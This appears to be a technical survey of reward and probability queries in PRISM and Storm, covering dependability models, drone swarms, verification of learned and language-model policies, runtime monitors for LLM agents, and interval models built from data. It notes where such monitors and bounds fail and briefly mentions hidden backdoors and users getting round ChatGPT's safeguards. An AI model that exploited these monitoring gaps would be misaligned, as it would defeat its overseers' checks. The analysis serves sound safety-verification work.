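Dependability analysis is the oldest use of reward models, and its formulas are among the simplest. In *PRISM*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe an embedded control system with sensors, actuators and three kinds of processor. In their model, a sensor lasts a month on average and a processor lasts a year. The input processor also has a temporary fault about once a day, which a 30-second reboot fixes.

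The published part of the model is small enough to solve by hand. The controller has three sensors and needs at least two. With all three working, the first failure comes after 10 days on average, and the next after another 15. The query

`R{"time"}=? [ F s<2 ]`

therefore returns 25 days. Including permanent failures of the input processor reduces this to 23.8 days. Halving the processor's failure rate would gain the designer about half a day, whereas a fourth sensor would add about a week, so the sensors are the part to improve. The reboots matter much less, since 30 of them in a month take only 15 minutes.

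The benchmark suite measures this controller's operating time until failure, with `R{"up"}=? [ F "down" ]`, or up to a time limit. It doesn't use the long-run operator S, which would return 0 because the controller is never repaired and eventually fails permanently.

For systems with repairs, long-run rewards make sense. The suite includes a mainframe that handles jobs of high and low priority, and PRISM measures its long-run throughput of high-priority jobs with

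`R{"thru_high"}=? [ S ]`

Another model represents a cluster of workstations in two groups. `R{"percent_op"}=? [ I=T ]` gives the expected percentage of workstations that are working at time T. `R{"time_not_min"}=? [ C<=T ]` gives how long the cluster is expected to spend below the minimum quality of service up to time T, and `R{"num_repairs"}=? [ C<=T ]` gives the expected number of repairs over the same period. A manager needs all three, because a cluster can average many working machines and still spend hours below the minimum.

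Averages also don't show how much a level such as queue length varies. To compute the variance, Kwiatkowska and colleagues add a second reward structure that gives each state the square of its queue length. The variance at time t is the expected value of this reward at t minus the square of the expected queue length. This works for the instantaneous operator but not for accumulated rewards, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares.

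### Delivery drones

*Successful Swarms*, by Gu, Hunt and colleagues, uses probabilities instead of expected time and energy, which seem natural measures for a robot or drone mission. It models drones that carry parcels from a hub to surrounding regions. A CTMC records each drone's region and its battery level, which is high, mid, low or critical. PRISM runs alongside the mission and estimates the probability that the drones will complete it. The operator can also try out changes in the model, such as adding drones.

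Expected time would be an awkward measure here. The drones can crash, so a mission may never finish, and `R{"time"}=? [ F "done" ]` would then be infinite. The usual fix is to include failure in the target, but a swarm that crashes in the first minute would then have a very short expected time. A query about speed would therefore need a second query about whether the mission succeeds.

The battery is part of the state for a similar reason. What matters to a drone is whether its own battery runs out on this trip, and the average energy use doesn't determine that. Recording the level makes the limit apply to each run, as the leak counter did for the agent, but it also makes the model larger. One drone with one task needs only 71 to 113 states. For five tasks in the nearest region, the model grows quickly with the number of drones:

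| Drones | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 79,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 270 million |
| 5 | 12 billion |

An extra task for a single drone adds only 120 states. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend the model for missions with few drones and many tasks. For larger missions, they use simulated runs, which give an answer within a second.

### Where the numbers come from

The rewards in these studies are physical or countable quantities, such as time, energy and lost messages. These are the same for everyone who measures them, so the choice of reward is rarely controversial. The probabilities come from more varied sources. In network protocols, many of them are part of the specification. The zeroconf protocol, for example, requires a device to pick its address at random, so the exact chance of picking a used one can be calculated from the number of devices. Failure rates of sensors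 and processors have to come from experience with the parts. Gu and colleagues took the movement and battery rates of their drones from a simulator.

People also wrote most of the models by hand, often starting from earlier ones. The embedded controller began as a Petri net, another kind of model for concurrent systems, and one of the FireWire models began as a manual simplification of the protocol. But a program generated the files for some models, such as one of a robot that moves safely around people. Both steps are harder for the software agent, because no specification gives its 0.1 chance of a leak and there is no obvious list of the states it can be in.

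Most of these studies are demonstrations. Forejt and colleagues present the disk controller to illustrate their method, and the server study mainly shows that a very large quantile computation can finish. The disk policies come closest to changing a design, because a manufacturer could install them. The calculations for zeroconf and the embedded controller can inform a decision, but the zeroconf results are consistent with a choice already written into the standard.

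The accuracy figures in these studies compare one calculation with another, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with measurements. Each property in the benchmark suite comes with expected results, which PRISM's test mode compares with newly computed values. The expected results come from earlier model checking, so a match shows that the software still works, not that a real cluster needs as many repairs as the model predicts. Gu and colleagues report that their fast estimates are within 2% of the exact solution, but both come from the same drone model. If the model's battery drain rate were wrong by half, both numbers would be wrong but could still agree to within 2%.

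## Have reward properties been checked on learned policies and language-model agents?

Since 2022, researchers have used Storm to check policies that neural networks learned by trial and error, and since 2025 they have also checked the choices of language models. Almost all of these checks compute the probability that a run reaches a bad state. One study proposes computing an expected cumulative quantity for a language-model agent but reports no value.

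### From a trained policy to a Markov chain

A trained network takes the current state and returns an action, so it is a policy like any other, and fixing it in an MDP gives an induced Markov chain. A program can build this chain without looking inside the network:

1. Someone writes the environment as an MDP, usually in PRISM's language.
2. The program asks the network for its action in the initial state.
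3. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with the probabilities from the MDP.
4. It does the same for each new state until there are none left.
5. Storm checks the resulting chain.

If the network controlling the two-action agent picks `careful` at work, the program never visits the state `leak`, and the chain has two states instead of three. The saving can be considerable for a larger model, because the program skips everything the policy never reaches.

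Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez built this procedure into a tool called COOL-MC, which they presented in 2022. In 2024, Gross and Spieker extended it to policies that choose at random. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the same construction, in which each entry of the chain is an average over the policy's choices:

P^π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

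Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. For the policy that picks `fast` with probability 1/3, the chain stays in `work` with probability 0.9, moves to `leak` with probability 1/30, and to `done` with probability 1/15.

Rewards carry over to the induced chain in the same way. The expected reward of a step from s is r_S(s) + Σ_a π(a | s) · r_A(s, a), so every R query would work on the chain. In practice, papers tend to omit the rewards from the induced chain. The quantum paper, for example, defines a reward function for its MDP but not for its induced chain. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that the reward function is for training policies and is not needed for verification.

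Several recent studies apply the construction to ordinary reinforcement learning. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper named after the tool, trains a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons to order blood platelets for an inventory, then checks PCTL properties of the policy's ordering behaviour. An expected-cost query seems an obvious fit here, since ordering too much wastes platelets and ordering too little leaves patients without them. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) also builds induced chains for Storm, and describes such a chain as a full characterisation of a policy's observable behaviour. If so, only costs would need to be added to the chain to run a cost query.

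*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models' explanations of policies against model-checking results. Its queries compute the highest probability of reaching a goal and the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state. The paper points out that the first equals an expected total reward if the system earns 1 on entering the goal and nothing otherwise. A reachability query is therefore a very narrow kind of reward query, in which each run earns either 0 or 1. For leaks by the original software agent, such a query returns 0.5, whereas the expected number of leaks is 1.

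### Language models as decision-makers

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, replaced the trained network with a language model. An encoder turns the current state into a prompt, the model responds in text, and a parser extracts an action. If the parser finds no valid action, it uses a default or raises an error. The result therefore applies to the prompt, the model and the parser together. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same response.

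They tested five small open models in three environments. A taxi has to avoid running out of fuel, a walker has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and a trader has to avoid bankruptcy. Each query has the form `P=? [ F bad ]`, and these are the results, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
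|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | out of time |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because the walker never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start. The four states and ten transitions fit a model that always answers "up". From the top row, the walker then bumps into the edge or slips sideways for ever. With a reward of 1 per step, the query `R{"steps"}=? [ F ("water" | "goal") ]` would have exposed this by returning infinity.

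The zeros for the taxi need similar care. The prompt tells the model to reach the petrol station and doesn't mention passengers, so a taxi could pass without completing a single job, just as a trader could avoid bankruptcy by never buying anything. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and the parser twice failed to find a valid action, so the default action may partly explain its result.

Gross and colleagues say they aimed to show that such checks are feasible, not to find good prompts or policies. Their study shows this for small models of the environment (the largest chain has 691 states), but it doesn't show how well current language models would do.

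They also state that their tool supports more complex properties, and that they kept to reachability because the language models performed poorly. The training rewards would have been of little use as costs, because they are designed to guide learning and nobody needs to cap their total. The taxi, for example, gets −21 for picking up a passenger and 0 for a successful drop-off, with larger penalties when it is further from its next stop. To cap distance or late arrivals, the modeller would have to add a separate reward structure.

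### Networks written by a language model

In weight-space programming, a language model writes the weights of a small neural network directly, without any training. This is possible because simple rules translate into a few neurons. If a variable f only takes whole-number values, then

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c), where relu(z) = max(0, z),

is 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise. One more neuron can combine several such tests into an "and".

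Gross gives the language model the PRISM code of the environment, the property and the shape of the network. The language model writes the network's weights and can repair them using a dataset of optimal actions. COOL-MC then checks the network. If the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and some sample states, and tries again.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote policies for three environments in 18 runs. All 18 policies reached the best possible probability before any repair. Four of six policies written for a transporter with two jobs also completed three jobs with probability 1.

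In a separate test, Gross used the "until" operator to require the policy to keep a reserve of fuel. All six runs ended with a policy that met this requirement. In one run, the dataset repair raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but broke the requirement, and a round of feedback from the model checker restored it. This is good evidence that matching an optimal policy in most states does not guarantee good behaviour over a whole sequence of actions, because one wrong action in a critical state can be enough to cause a failure.

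Gross prefers PCTL to rewards, arguing that a reward function that penalises collisions only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. This is a sound objection to training on a single summed reward. The same weakness appeared earlier, when no fixed penalty per leak singled out the policies with half a leak per job. The objection doesn't apply to the R operator, which can put a separate bound on each reward structure.

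The "until" operator also ignores everything after the first violation. `P=? [ !"leak" U "done" ]`, the probability that the agent finishes without a leak, is 1/2 both for the policy that always acts `fast` and for the one-strike policy, which switches to `careful` after the first leak. Yet the first policy causes an average of one leak per job, and the second causes half a leak.

### Text generation as a Markov chain

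In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb check the text that a language model generates. Each state of their Markov chain is the text so far, and each transition adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model has thousands of tokens to choose from at every step, so their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps only the most likely ones, stopping when their combined probability reaches α or their number reaches k. All other tokens lead to a single end state.

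A scoring function then assigns each text a whole number that measures, for example, its sentiment or whether it leans towards male or female terms. For the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five further tokens, the Mistral model produced a male-leaning text with probability 0.0365 and a female-leaning one with probability 0.0030. For the first line of *Lolita*, the larger of two Gemma models came close to the original text with probability 0.33, and the smaller did so with probability 0.06.

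The group calls these results exact, which is true of the shortened process but not of the language model. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The tool never examines the texts that make up the other 67%, so 0.0365 is a lower bound and the true probability may be much higher. In a test of readability with α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the guaranteed coverage is 0.6%, and the cap k can reduce it further.

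Gross and colleagues tested how much the cap matters. For two tokens and α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005, while the chain grew from 499 states to 9,637. The difference may well be larger for longer texts.

All the queries in this study use F or G inside the P operator. The study could easily have included an expected value, because the score is already part of the state. An instantaneous reward, `I=5`, would give the average lean after five tokens, even though some scores are negative.

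### Models learned from an agent's behaviour

The studies above start from a complete model of the environment. Nobody has such a model for an agent that repairs software or works in a household, so two other projects estimate one from records of what the agent did.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that monitors an agent's inputs and outputs and turns them into transitions between developer-defined states. The program estimates the probabilities of an MDP from the observed frequencies and keeps updating them while the agent runs. It periodically converts the MDP to PRISM's language and checks it with Storm.

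The example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug". After forming a hypothesis, it searches the code base with probability 0.75 and looks for similar function calls with probability 0.25. Koohestani lists three quantities to compute: the maximum probability of a fix, the maximum probability of never writing one, and the minimum expected number of cycles to completion, written `Emin=?`. A very high number of cycles would suggest the agent is stuck in a loop, and the program could stop it when it goes over budget.

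The last quantity is a reachability reward, written `Rmin=? [ F ... ]` in PRISM. This is the clearest proposal in these studies to compute an expected cumulative cost for a language-model agent, but the paper reports no value.

The minimum is also the wrong choice for a budget, because it assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Suppose the program monitors a software agent that acts `fast` with probability 1/3. The minimum expected number of steps is 11, which fits a budget of 12, but this agent takes 15.5 on average. To predict that average, the program has to use the observed action frequencies as the policy and check the induced chain. The target also needs to include both success and failure, since the result could otherwise be infinite.

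In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) learn a Markov chain instead of an MDP. Experts choose yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. The program estimates transition probabilities by counting the transitions in recorded runs. In their household example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from one state lead to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

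The group adds a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition, so that the model doesn't treat those missing from the records as impossible. While the agent runs, the program looks up the current state's value of `P=? [ G !unsafe ]`, the probability that the agent stays safe from then on. For driving, the group translates some rules with time limits into an extra automaton, and the query then checks whether the automaton ever reports a violation. The lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for driving.

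### Which operators did the studies use?

| Study | Model | Query | Expected cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, on decisions | known MDP, language model as policy | P with F | no |
| Gross and colleagues, on text | Markov chain of texts | P with F and G | no |
| Koohestani | MDP learned while the agent runs | P, including G; `Emin` | proposed, no value |
| Wang and colleagues | Markov chain learned from records | P with G | no |
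| *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* | known MDP | P with F | no |
| Gross | known MDP, written network as policy | P with F and U | no |

None of these studies reports an expected cumulative cost. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) comes closest because it works with total rewards, but it does so for reinforcement learning rather than language models.

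Limits on accumulated cost do appear, but they are built into the state. The taxi model keeps the fuel level as a variable, so "the taxi runs out of fuel" means that it has used up the tank since its last stop. This is the counter method described earlier. The trader's capital and Gross's fuel reserve work the same way. These studies have therefore checked the probability of exceeding a budget where the environment already had a variable for it, but not how much an agent uses on average or how much damage it does after the first failure.

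*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent verification, reviews 38 studies and states that none of them "applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to LLM agent plans". Its own account of ProbGuard, one of the 38, is evidence against this, since both an appendix and a table describe ProbGuard as using PCTL on a learned Markov chain. The survey also recommends, as a future extension of ProbGuard, learning a chain from records and checking PCTL properties on it, although ProbGuard's central query is already a PCTL query on such a chain.

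*VeriPlan* (2025), another of the 38 studies, translates a language model's plan into PRISM's language and checks it with PRISM and with Storm's Python interface. Its rules are written in linear temporal logic, not PCTL. The claim is true only if a relevant study has to combine a tool like PRISM, a PCTL formula and a plan written in advance.

The clearer counterexamples are outside the 38 studies. Dantas and colleagues mention one, AgentGuard. They don't cite another, the study of language models as decision-makers, which appeared about seven months before their May 2026 search. They repeated the search in September and list ten relevant studies that the first search missed, including AgentGuard. The claim is therefore doubtful for their own collection and wrong for the field as a whole.

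### When the agent remembers more than the model

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the present state. Gross and colleagues met this condition by putting only the current state in the prompt. Deployed agents usually also receive their earlier actions, the results and their own notes. Checking the memoryless version provides little evidence about these agents, because the same model may choose differently once its prompt includes what went wrong.

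A learned model has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose the software agent follows the one-strike policy because it remembers its first leak, but the model has only the states `work`, `leak` and `done`. In 1,000 jobs, the agent spends about 15,000 steps at work. About 500 of them lead to a leak and 1,000 finish the job. The learned chain therefore moves from `work` to `leak` with probability 1/30 and to `done` with probability 1/15. The policy that acts `fast` with probability 1/3 produces exactly the same chain.

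| Quantity | Real agent | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected leaks per job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected steps per job | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Probability of at least one leak | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of at least two leaks | 0 | 1/9 |

The learned chain gives the right averages but the wrong probabilities. The averages are right because the expected number of visits to each state has to balance arrivals and departures, and the chain has the same balance equations as the recorded jobs. With enough complete jobs, the chain therefore gives the correct expected total for any cost attached to its states and transitions, however much the agent remembers. This guarantee does not cover the probability of reaching a bad state, which is the quantity nearly all of these studies compute.

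The protection covers only whole jobs, counted from the start, so it fails for a program that makes predictions while the agent is running. After its first leak, the one-strike agent will never leak again, but the learned chain still predicts another leak with probability 1/3 and an average of 0.5 more leaks before the job ends. The protection also fails for `C<=t`, because the chain can get the timing of leaks wrong.

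Adding one fact to the state, whether the agent has already leaked, makes the model of this agent exact. In general, the hard part is knowing which facts matter. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the model records only that the stove is on and the robot is away, an absence of one minute looks the same as an absence of nine. The group says that safe operation requires tracking the elapsed time, so the state has to include it.

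Koohestani lets a state include the agent's notes or conversation history, but developers must define the states by hand. He lists automatic abstraction as future work and suggests borrowing ideas from partially observable MDPs. Wang and his colleagues also rely on experts for their list of facts. The experts can rule out impossible states and transitions, which removes some errors but doesn't add any facts missing from their list.

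### The cost of a larger model

The most faithful state for a language model is the whole text so far, as in LLMCHECKER. The model's next token depends only on that text, so the Markov assumption holds, but the chain becomes a tree that grows with every token. With up to 15 continuations per step, there are at most about 760,000 texts of five tokens but up to 577 billion of ten, and an agent's conversation can run to many thousands of tokens. The largest chain in the LLMCHECKER study had 260,351 states. Generating its text took more than six hours, and building and checking the model took another seven.

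A list of yes-or-no facts keeps the model smaller, but each new fact can double the number of states. Twenty facts allow about a million combinations, most of which will be rare or missing in the records.

When a language model acts as the policy, querying it is the slow part. DeepSeek-R1 took 15,276 seconds on the frozen lake, or about 15 minutes for each of the 17 states. Llama needed about one second per state for the trader. Even at that speed, querying the model for a chain with 10 million states, which PRISM can normally handle, would take almost four months. Gross and colleagues likewise found that querying the language model took most of the running time.

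With fixed random seeds, the program checks one deterministic version of the language model, and another seed could give a different policy. Checking all versions exactly would require the probability of every answer, which the software that ran the models did not provide. Gross and colleagues expect that with these probabilities they could use the 2024 method for policies that choose at random.

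Someone also has to write the environment as an MDP. Language models could help, but Dantas and colleagues found that they did poorly on a related task, translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. A model checker would accept an MDP that had valid syntax but described the wrong problem, and its results would not apply to the intended environment.

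According to the same survey, existing verification systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software engineering tasks can take hundreds. Dantas and colleagues suggest verifying only the critical parts of a long plan, such as a login or the deletion of files, and treating the rest more coarsely. This could work well for rules about the order of events, but it is riskier for a cap on accumulated harm, because many small harms in the unverified parts can together exceed the cap.

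## What does a verified cost bound mean when the model is estimated from data?

Suppose a model checker calculates, with no rounding or solver error, that the agent leaks once per job on average. The real agent may still leak twice as often, because the result depends on two estimated probabilities.

### How errors in the probabilities affect the result

Let p be the probability that a step at work leads to a leak, and q the probability that it finishes the job. The expected number of leaks x satisfies x = (1 − p − q)·x + p·(1 + x), so x = p/q. If both probabilities are estimated at 0.1, the expected number of leaks is 1. If the modeller knows only that each lies between 0.08 and 0.12, it can range from 0.08/0.12 = 2/3 to 0.12/0.08 = 1.5. The point estimates satisfy a cap of 1.2 expected leaks per job, but the cap is unproven given these ranges.

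For small errors, the relative error in p/q is roughly the relative error in p minus the relative error in q. An error of 0.005 in q hardly matters when q is 0.1, but it can make the estimate of p/q useless when q is 0.006. If p is at most 0.12, the worst case is 12 leaks when q may be as low as 0.01 and 120 when it may be as low as 0.001, and it grows without limit as the lower bound on q approaches 0. An operator who worries about leaks will probably measure p with care, but q, which only describes how soon the agent finishes, matters just as much.

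A time limit bounds the cost whatever q is. `C<=t` covers t − 1 moments at which the agent can be leaking, each with probability at most p, so its value is at most p·(t − 1). With p at most 0.12, `C<=10` is at most 1.08, even for an agent that never finishes.

Small errors in a model's probabilities can also affect the result more than the choice of policy does. In a model of the board game First Orchard, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each side of the die range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The players' best chance of winning, 0.6314 with a fair die, can then be anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961. The group notes that this effect is much larger than the effect of the players' strategy.

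### Models with intervals

An interval DTMC gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of one probability. Any distribution that respects the limits and adds up to 1 is allowed. An interval MDP does the same for each action. Both are special cases of uncertain models, which consist of a set of possible transition functions. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* recommends intervals for probabilities estimated from data, and the modeller writes them directly into the command:

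```
[] s=0 -> [0.76,0.84]:(s'=0) + [0.08,0.12]:(s'=1) + [0.08,0.12]:(s'=2);
```

With this line in the agent's DTMC, `R{"leaks"}max=? [ F "done" ]` returns 1.5 and the version with `min` returns 2/3.

In an interval MDP, the query has to specify how to resolve both the policy and the probabilities, in that order. `R{"leaks"}minmax=? [ F "done" ]` gives the lowest expected number of leaks that a policy can guarantee if the probabilities are as bad as the intervals allow. Outside the target, the equation for each state is

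x_s = min over actions a of [ r(s, a) + max over allowed distributions μ of Σ_{s′} μ(s′) · x_{s′} ]

To find the inner maximum, we first give every successor its lower limit, then assign the remaining probability to the successors with the highest expected cost. For the agent at work, the lower limits add up to 0.92, which leaves 0.08. Of this, 0.04 goes to `leak`, which brings it to its upper limit, and the rest goes to `work`. The worst distribution is therefore 0.80 for `work`, 0.12 for `leak` and 0.08 for the third successor. Solving x = 0.80·x + 0.12·(1 + x) gives an expected cost of 1.5.

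The true probabilities may be fixed but unknown, or they may change from one visit to the next within their limits. Volk and colleagues point out that both cases give the same result for expected rewards of this kind.

Uncertainty can also change which policy is best. Suppose the agent has rarely acted `fast`, so the probability of finishing in a `fast` step could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. The agent has used `careful` much more, so its probability is known to lie between 0.045 and 0.055. Under the point estimates, `fast` is better, with 11 expected steps against 20. In the worst case, `fast` takes 1.1/0.04 = 27.5 expected steps and `careful` takes 1/0.045 ≈ 22.2, so the robust policy is `careful`.

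### From recorded steps to a guarantee

The intervals usually come from counting. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard method:

1. Count how often the system took each action in each state, and where it went next.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each transition, for example a Clopper–Pearson interval, which misses the true probability with a chance of at most γ.
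3. To reach an overall confidence of 1 − δ, set γ to δ divided by the number of transitions.

The chance that at least one interval misses its true value is at most the sum of their individual chances of missing, which is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true model, and the worst-case value is a valid bound on the true expected cost. This holds for all policies at once, so a designer may choose the policy after seeing the data.

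Suppose the records contain 1,000 steps at work, of which 100 led to a leak and 100 finished the job. For an overall confidence of 95%, p and q each lie between about 0.079 and 0.125, and the expected number of leaks is between about 0.63 and 1.6. With a hundred times as much data and the same frequencies, that last range narrows to 0.95 to 1.05. The 95% refers to the data collection, not to the jobs, and means that at most one data set in 20 leads to a wrong bound on the expected number of leaks.

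Rare events require far more data. If jobs are so long that the 1,000 steps contain a single leak and a single completion, the estimate is still one leak per job, but the upper bound is about 800. If the steps contain no completion, the lower limit for q is 0 and the bound is infinite. Schnitzer and colleagues mention that queries that depend on which transitions are possible are commonly handled by assuming that the possible successors are known and replacing a lower limit of 0 with a tiny ε. This is dangerous for an expected cost because the worst case becomes p/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and p at most 0.12, it is 120,000, which comes from the choice of ε rather than the records.

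Severe harms cause the same problem even when q is well known. If an agent has run for 1,000 steps without leaking a database of a million records, the 95% upper limit on the probability of such a leak is about 0.003 per step. The expected number of leaked records could therefore be as high as 3,000 per step. Lowering that bound to one record per step would take about three million steps without such a leak.

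ProbGuard and AgentGuard, the monitoring programs for language-model agents, use single estimates rather than intervals. For example, ProbGuard's estimate of a 16.85% chance that the stove is on has a 95% interval of about 12% to 23%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The method treats every recorded step from a state as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Suppose one job in 100 involves a faulty file format that makes the agent leak 100 times, and no other job leaks. The average is then one leak per job. A sample of 100 jobs has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of containing no faulty file. The records then contain about 1,000 steps at work without a leak, so the method puts p below 0.005 and the expected number of leaks below about 0.06. The bound is therefore roughly 16 times too low in more than a third of all data sets, despite the claimed confidence of 95%.

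The steps within a job are not independent here, because they all depend on the file format. A learned chain still gives the right average for whole jobs in the long run, but the confidence interval around that average is wrong. Treating each job as one sample avoids assuming that steps are independent, but it requires a limit on the leaks in a single job, as the statistical methods for simulated runs did.

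The behaviour also has to stay the same after the recording ends. A new version of the language model, a new kind of customer or an attacker can change p suddenly, and more data from before the change doesn't help. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), relaxes this condition somewhat by aiming for policies that work across many environments whose parameters follow an unknown distribution. This covers ordinary variation between customers, but not a change in the distribution itself.

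Finally, the model must include the right states. If the agent can also email records to a stranger and the model has no state for this, widening the intervals will not account for it.

These problems can spread from one model to another. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that links several models and estimates their parameters from data and expert knowledge. In its example, a robot helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. A CTMC gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds, which is then used as a parameter in a separate model of the dressing. The robot's success rate depends on the position of the peg and the lighting, so the group proposes measuring it in preliminary tests. If those tests take place in a bright room and the robot then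 works in a dark hallway, the results of both models will be wrong.

### Using relations between the probabilities

Giving each probability its own interval often allows combinations that can't occur. Schnitzer and colleagues give an example with two probabilities, θ and 1 − θ, each estimated from data to lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose a job has two steps, one that costs 1 with probability θ and another that costs 1 with probability 1 − θ, and that each costs 0 otherwise. The expected total is exactly 1 for every θ, but the separate intervals give a range from 0.8 to 1.4. Since both probabilities are at least 0.4 and they sum to 1, neither can be above 0.6, which narrows the range to 0.8 to 1.2. Getting exactly 1 requires using the same θ in both steps.

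Their method starts from a parametric MDP, whose probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters. In a Mars rover example, the chance of receiving a signal is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the reliabilities of two satellite channels, and v₁ and v₂ are known factors that depend on the rover's position. The method computes an interval for each formula and keeps only the parameter values that fit all the intervals. Finding the best policy for this exact set is NP-hard in general. Their most practical approximation uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each formula over the set, then solves an ordinary interval MDP with these tighter limits.

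They tested it on 100,000 simulated runs per model at a confidence of 99.9%. The table gives bounds on the expected reward of the policy that is optimal in the true model, which the group knew:

| Model | States | Separate intervals | With shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting Game (150) | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement (1000) | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
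| Glider (106, 99) | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |
| Parallel Betting (10) | 21,006 | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 |
| Parallel Betting (20) | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | out of time |

If the reward in the Glider model measured a harm, the same data would support a cap of 76 instead of 35,254. The published result for a smaller Glider model can't be right as printed, because its wide range starts at 62.3, above the entire narrow range (58.8 to 59.1) that it should contain.

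The last model timed out after two hours because it has 185,209 different formulas, and each needs two linear programs. A faster approximation, which computes limits only for the parameters, took 11 minutes and gave a range of 25.4 to 31.7. But it isn't reliably better than separate intervals, since it gave a range of 24 to 687 for the Engagement model.

All of this depends on the formulas being right, which the method can partly check. If they are right, the probability that no parameter values fit all the intervals is at most δ, so finding none is good evidence against the model. In that case, the user can fall back on the separate intervals. The check can't detect a missing state if the formulas still fit the data without it.

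There are other ways to use data more efficiently. Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, built an earlier learning method on PRISM's interval MDPs. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, treat uncertainty in a system's separate components as independent and report that this reduces the number of samples needed.

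### Support in PRISM and Storm

*PRISM 4.8* (Parker, 2023) announced the tool's first support for interval DTMCs and interval MDPs. According to the property section of PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, the R operator works on these models only for the reward until the system reaches a target or satisfies a co-safe formula. The section does not list time-limited, total, discounted or long-run rewards. The main changes in PRISM 4.11 don't mention uncertain models. The parameter-learning method is an extension by Schnitzer and colleagues.

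A modeller who needs a time limit can add a step counter and stop at `F ("done" | steps=10)`. The worst-case probabilities may then differ from step to step, so the bound remains valid but can be looser.

PRISM also treats the intervals of modules that move together as independent. Two agents running the same software have equal leak probabilities, but the interval model allows 0.08 for one and 0.12 for the other.

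Storm added interval models and robust value iteration in version 1.9.0 (August 2024). Version 1.12.0 (March 2026) added verification of interval DTMCs, and version 1.13.0 (May 2026) added bounded model checking for interval DTMCs and MDPs. It is unclear from the 1.13.0 announcement whether this includes cumulative rewards. The latest version, 1.14.0 (August 2026), has no major changes listed for interval models.

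### World models and guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound that others can check. In probabilistic model checking, these are the MDP, the formula and the tool. The proposal also allows a set of world models, such as an interval MDP. Alessandro Abate worked on both this proposal and the parameter-learning method.

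The group's main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. Testers may miss a serious fault, and someone could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also carry over only if the conditions of use resemble the test. A self-driving car may complete a million safe miles before other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such changes a certainty with powerful AI, because they expect it to create new situations. They conclude that strong guarantees need an explicit model.

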